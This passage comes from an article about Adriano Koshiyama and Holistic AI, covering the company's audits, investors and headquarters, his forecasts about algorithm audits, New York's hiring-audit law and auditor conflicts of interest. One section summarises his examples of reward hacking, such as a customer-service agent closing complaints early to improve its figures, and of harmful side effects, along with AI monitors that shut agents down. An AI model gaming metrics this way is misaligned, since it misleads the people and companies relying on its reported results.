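Wikimedia seems to have turned down the last one. It replied that it would review its existing terms "to make it less US-centric" and make the contact information easy to find. Dimi and Michele reported in Wikimedia Europe's policy newsletter that the Foundation published the audit and an implementation report, so anyone can compare the advice with the response.

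KPMG (2025) compared the reports from the first round and found that only Wikimedia's had no negative findings, so the language problem was evidently too small to count as one. Wikipedia may have complied best of all the platforms, but it also had fewer ways to fail, since the Act's rules on advertising and online marketplaces barely apply to it. The auditing may also have been lenient. DSA Observatory found auditors "mostly quite generous" to their clients when judging how they dealt with the broader risks to society. Holistic AI's advice on the terms of use was at least specific, though it concerned one of the simpler duties.

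The audit shows little about the company's technical methods, because audits under the Act are only at level 1 on Koshiyama's scale. Checking whether the terms of use exist in Bulgarian takes legal care, but it is much less technical than measuring error rates in a hiring tool.

### Other customers and Gartner's rating

Koshiyama's biography credits him with leading efforts "to accelerate AI transformation" at several organisations, including Wikimedia, the tyre maker Michelin, the Spanish insurer Mapfre, the recruitment group Allegis and Unilever. Judging by the published work, the Wikimedia project was a legal compliance audit, so the phrase is an odd description of it. In a June 2026 press release, Holistic AI (2026) gave a slightly different list, with eBay and the drug company GSK but without Michelin or Wikimedia. AI Magazine adds Siemens and Starling Bank, citing the company's website.

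Such lists do not show whether a customer runs all its AI systems through the platform or bought a single audit. Holistic AI has also published a testimonial from an unnamed senior IT leader at Allegis, who says the platform gave the group a clearer view of how it uses AI and is helping it build trust with senior leaders, customers and partners. The testimonial supports the claim that Allegis uses the software, but it includes no numbers.

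Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026. A Magic Quadrant plots vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Holistic AI reports that it was a Challenger among 13 vendors, which is Gartner's term for those that do well on execution but less well on vision. This is slightly surprising for a company that emphasizes its research roots so much, since it means Gartner thought more of its ability to deliver than of its plans.

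In a companion report, Gartner scored the products for particular uses. According to Holistic AI, its platform came first for AI risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, and in the top three for governing AI agents. The company left the runner-up's score out of its announcement, so the size of its lead is unclear. It also described itself as the only specialist vendor that is both a Challenger and first for risk and compliance, which adds nothing to the ranking because only one vendor can come first.

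### Investors, and another company called Holistic AI

On 18 March 2024, Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment of an undisclosed amount in Holistic AI. The fund belongs to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and backs start-ups that it thinks will improve the internet and the technology industry.

AI Expert Network's profile of Koshiyama and Kazim's company, *Holistic AI*, mentions the Mozilla investment and says the company is "currently raising a $200 million funding round", but that round almost certainly belonged to a different company in Paris. A Bloomberg News report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2024) says that a group of scientists from Google DeepMind had spent months pitching investors on a project called Holistic AI. On 21 May 2024 they announced a new name, H, and $220 million in initial financing. The backers included Amazon, Samsung, the software firm UiPath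 and the billionaires Bernard Arnault and Eric Schmidt. Tech.eu's *Ex-Deepmind employees raise $220M for "AGI" model* (2024) also reports the financing and the change of name.

According to Euronews (2024), Charles Kantor, who had been at Stanford, and Laurent Sifre, formerly of DeepMind, were among the founders of H in late 2023. Koshiyama and Kazim had registered their company three years earlier. H builds AI models and agents, while Koshiyama's company sells software for overseeing them. The two are easy to confuse because, for a few months in 2024, both were called Holistic AI and were in the news for raising money, and H had staff in London as well as Paris.

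*Holistic AI Inc*, the company's entry in the investment database Preqin, lists $35 million in venture funding from unspecified investors in May 2024. This may be a real round that the company never publicised, or Preqin may have combined details from two other stories. Mozilla Ventures launched its whole fund with $35 million in 2022, and H announced its financing in May 2024. Without a named investor, there is no good reason to rely on Preqin's figure.

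The software directory ToolJunction, in its entry *Holistic AI*, lists Tola Capital, Premji Invest, Dallas Venture Capital, Mozilla and some start-up programmes among the investors, but gives no dates or amounts. Of these, only Mozilla has confirmed its investment, and it gave no figure, so any estimate of the company's total funding would be a guess.

On 25 June 2026, Holistic AI announced that Vahé Torossian, a venture partner at the Seattle venture firm Tola Capital, had joined its board of directors. The announcement does not identify Tola as an investor, but it ends with a paragraph describing the firm, which suggests that the two companies have a business relationship.

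Torossian spent 31 years at Microsoft, where he was president for Western Europe and later ran the division behind Dynamics 365 and the Power Platform. He then led revenue and partnerships at the software company Builder.ai. His experience is in selling software to large organisations through partners, and Kazim said it would help Holistic AI expand globally. Holistic AI helps its customers keep track of tools like the Power Platform, which lets office workers build programs with little or no code.

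### California and the two chief executives

Holistic AI, which Koshiyama leads, has moved its headquarters from London to California, apparently by late 2024. Bloor Research lists its headquarters at 18 Soho Square in London, which was also the registered office of Holistic AI Limited in May 2024. By that December the company was issuing press releases from San Jose. *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, an undated entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, puts the headquarters in the United States, with offices in Palo Alto and London. The company's website now lists offices in San Francisco and on Bedford Square in London, and AI Magazine gives the headquarters as California. The British company was still active in May 2024, so the headquarters may have moved without the British company being closed.

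Koshiyama and Kazim are co-chief executives of Holistic AI, according to their company biographies and a September 2026 listing in AI Magazine. Preqin calls Kazim the chief executive and Koshiyama only a co-founder, but the company and the more recent magazine listing are better evidence. Koshiyama also advises a group on AI risks and accountability at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes principles for AI.

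How Koshiyama and Kazim divide the work is unclear. Their biographies credit both men, in almost the same words, with leading the company's work for large customers, and neither biography gives a separate area of responsibility. Kazim was the founder quoted in the announcements about Mozilla, Wikipedia and Torossian, which suggests that he often speaks for the business. Koshiyama may run the technical side, given his training and his recent papers on red teaming, a service the company sells, but Kazim has also co-written some of the company's technical research.

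## What has he argued in public, and what are the objections?

Koshiyama's main public claim is that algorithm audits will become as normal as financial audits, and that the law will eventually require them. He has made this claim in articles he wrote with Kazim and other colleagues for the OECD's AI policy website. The two essays he published under his own name in 2025 are about AI agents and rely much less on audits.

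### The comparison with financial audits

In *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim (2021) expected that there would soon be billions of algorithms, many of them making decisions in real time with hardly any human involvement. They expected public concern to shift from data protection, the worry of the 2010s, to how algorithms behave. Scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data were already pushing governments to legislate. Companies would therefore need a formal way to show that their algorithms were "legal, ethical and safe", and the financial audit was a familiar model. Certificates for systems or for the engineers who build them would follow, and later insurance.

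This explains why governments might want some check on algorithms, but it doesn't show that the check will be an audit. The precedent given is data protection. The EU's main data protection law makes companies keep records and assess their own risks, and regulators can investigate and fine them, but it has no general requirement to hire an outside auditor.

Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to work from. An algorithm auditor often has to choose the standard, and the hiring tool above passed one measure of bias and failed another. Koshiyama and colleagues partly conceded this in July 2024, writing that audits "are becoming the norm in AI" but that their success would depend on how well the field standardised them. They also thought a general audit was unlikely to fully satisfy either New York's hiring law or the EU's Digital Services Act, so each law would need its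 own kind of audit.

In *Is it enough to audit recruitment algorithms for bias?*, an article about the New York law, Koshiyama, Hilliard and colleagues (2022) argued that employers should have their tools audited for transparency, robustness and privacy as well as bias. They cite a study of video interviews in which a candidate's clothes and background changed the personality score that the software gave. Even if an employer told candidates that the software scores personality, they would not know why a bookshelf behind them mattered. If clothes and backgrounds affected men's and women's scores equally, a bias audit would miss the problem. The argument is sound, though most of its authors worked for a company that sold the wider audit they recommended.

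### How the forecast compares with the law

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to what Koshiyama predicted. Employers there may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the department's detailed rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect in July 2023.

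If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio from the hiring tool example, for race as well as sex. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Holistic AI objected to the second method during the public consultation because it can miss disparities when scores cluster at two extremes. Suppose 50 men score 90, 50 men score 10, 50 women score 55 and 50 women score 45. The median is 50, so half of each group is above it and the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score over 60, it will interview 50 men and no women.

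Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and 18 had posted one. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

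This does not mean that only 2% of the companies complied, because some may not hire in New York and much of the software may fall outside the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, the usual American warning level. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below that level if the calculation included applicants whose sex or race the employer had not recorded. For example, if a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.85. If it also selected four of another 20 women whose sex was not recorded, the true ratio would be 0.79.

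In 2022, Koshiyama, Hilliard and colleagues wrote that an employer would have to redevelop a tool that failed its bias test before legally using it, though they acknowledged that Local Law 144 did not explicitly say so. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

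Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, but the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Compliance may improve, because the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

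The 2022 article also predicted that other places would pass similar laws. Illinois already had a law on AI in video interviews, and broader rules took effect there in January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, describes them as amendments to the state's human rights law that require notifying people about the use of AI and ban using it to discriminate, but neither provision requires an audit.

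The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover only the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more systems but requires less outside scrutiny. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, so their makers must test them, document them and confirm that they meet the Act's requirements, but the makers can do all of this themselves. Outside assessors are involved mainly in certain biometric systems and in products such as medical devices, which already needed them. Public bodies and some private users, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's rights, and they too can do this themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, but a delay would not change who does the assessments.

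The 2021 forecast was right that audits would become a legal duty somewhere, and New York passed its law within months. The 2024 claim that audits were "becoming the norm" was too strong and still is, since companies more often have to assess themselves. The forecast about insurance was less accurate. Koshiyama and colleagues predicted that high-risk users would have to carry indemnity insurance, in line with the "requirements" of the EU's AI Liability Directive, but the directive was only a proposal, which the Commission dropped in 2025.

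### What he writes alone

In his first essay of 2025, *Are data scientists obsolete in the agentic era?*, published in Data Science Central, Koshiyama describes a team that once spent weeks predicting which customers would leave, and says an office worker can now build an AI agent to do it in hours. He thinks earlier software for automating machine learning changed little because data scientists designed it for themselves and it still needed their expertise. Agents can carry out every step, from collecting data to deploying the model. He thinks data scientists will survive if they take on other work, such as designing systems of agents or overseeing AI ethics and governance.

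He gives no evidence for the example and doesn't name the company that employed the team. Holistic AI's April 2026 newsletter has better figures, from Stanford's AI Index. The best models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 12% to 66% in two years, close to human performance. But in most business functions, truly agentic deployments were still in the single digits. He was right about where the technology was going, but companies have been slower to adopt it than he implies in the essay.

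The essay also raises a problem that he doesn't discuss for his auditing framework. The steps agents now perform are nearly the same as the five stages at which his auditor looks for risks. The auditor learns a lot from the developers' records of why they chose certain data or rejected a model. If an office worker asks an agent for a prediction and the agent makes these choices itself, there may be no such records and nobody to interview.

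In *A Day in the Life 2029, Powered by AI*, written for the trade association techUK in May 2025, Koshiyama (2025) argued that manual audits and spreadsheets cannot keep up with AI agents that make decisions in milliseconds. He proposed that people supervise patterns of behaviour instead of approving each task, while other AI systems monitor the agents, report problems and shut down any that misbehave. He advised companies to buy governance platforms that can do this, and Holistic AI sells such platforms.

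This is more a change of emphasis than of mind. He had already called for "real-time algorithm auditing" in the 2021 article, and in 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that one audit is never enough. An analyst quoted in Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) likewise says that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough". Gartner expects companies to spend $492 million on AI governance in 2026, so the demand he predicted in 2021 does exist, though much of it is for software.

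It is harder to say whether the software works. Gartner surveyed 360 organisations and found that those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance. But organisations that take governance seriously are more likely to buy a platform, so the survey can't show how much the platforms helped. Koshiyama does not explain in his essay who would check the AI systems that do the monitoring. If they share the agents' blind spots, they could miss the same mistakes.

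### Has he taken a position on catastrophic risk?

Koshiyama does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of it. He comes closest in the techUK essay, which discusses five main problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, presents the same five in the same order, though he does not mention it.

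Koshiyama applies the ideas of reward hacking and side effects to office work. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. His example is a customer service agent that closes complaints early to improve its satisfaction figures. For side effects, he imagines an inventory agent that cancels unprofitable orders and breaches contracts. The worst results he lists for a "misaligned" agent are regulatory penalties, disruption and damage to the company's reputation. This focus is reasonable in an essay for businesses, and it doesn't show that he dismisses larger dangers.

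His interviews add little. In *Two organisations at the heart of AI development in insurance*, an FF News interview at an industry event in Barcelona, the risks he discussed were cyber security and data leaks. Holistic AI announced an interview with him in the trade publication AiThority in December 2024, and he was listed as a speaker at HumanX, a technology conference, in 2025.

### Can an auditor be independent of the client who pays?

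The main objection to Koshiyama's programme is that a company may not judge its own customers fairly. On its website, Holistic AI offers a governance platform as well as bias audits for New York and audits under the Digital Services Act. In a 2022 notice about the OECD article, the company said that the platform itself "audits and assures" AI systems.

An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, while one that also sells software for fixing problems has a reason to find more of them. The conflict is worst when the customer already has the software. Suppose a bank uses the platform to test its hiring tool, then pays the same company for the tool's yearly bias audit. A bad result would suggest that the platform had missed something, so the auditor would be judging its own product. It is unclear whether any of Holistic AI's customers buy both for the same system.

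The published criticism is about the industry and does not single out Holistic AI. During New York's consultation in January 2023, a commenter who gave only the name Chris warned that AI auditors have their own economic interests and might favour large clients. Chris wanted the city to regulate them as other industries regulate their auditors. Holistic AI commented on the same page 18 days later, about small samples and the scoring measure. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by the American think tank Brookings in 2021, Alex Engler had already argued that the incentives were too weak for audits alone to produce accountability. He proposed specific standards and a regulator to enforce them.

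Gerchick and colleagues review similar worries, including "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a bad system look respectable. Another is "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering result. Koshiyama spent part of his doctorate trying to prevent backtest overfitting, which is the same problem in finance.

The regulations printed with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) address some of this by disqualifying an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the regulations don't clearly forbid the auditor from selling the employer a separate governance platform. The Digital Services Act is stricter. The auditor must not have sold the platform being audited other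 services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. Holistic AI had to meet these conditions when it audited Wikipedia.

Financial auditing, which Koshiyama takes as his model, had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and set up a body to inspect the firms. Bias auditors in New York have no such inspector. If algorithm audits come to resemble financial ones, Holistic AI may have to choose, for each customer, between auditing and selling software.

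Koshiyama does not answer the objection in the OECD articles or in his essays. The 2024 article calls for "independent" evaluation without saying what would make an auditor independent. Holistic AI would remove the worst conflict of interest if it adopted a policy of never auditing a system that its own platform monitors.

### His posts at the OECD and UCL

Holistic AI describes Koshiyama as an active advisory member of the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability. According to the OECD's page *AI Risk & Accountability*, the group studies how different frameworks for managing AI risk can work together, and promotes accountability for the harm AI causes. It advises but does not make law. The subject is close to his company's business, which makes both his expertise and his employer relevant. The OECD states under his articles that they express the authors' views and not necessarily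 its own.

The connection is probably good for business as well. He gave the Barcelona interview together with Luis Aranda of the OECD, at the stand of Mapfre, one of Holistic AI's customers. They talked partly about the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which includes Holistic AI's.

The information about his honorary research fellowship at UCL also comes from the company. British universities usually give this title to outside researchers who work with their staff, and it normally carries no salary.
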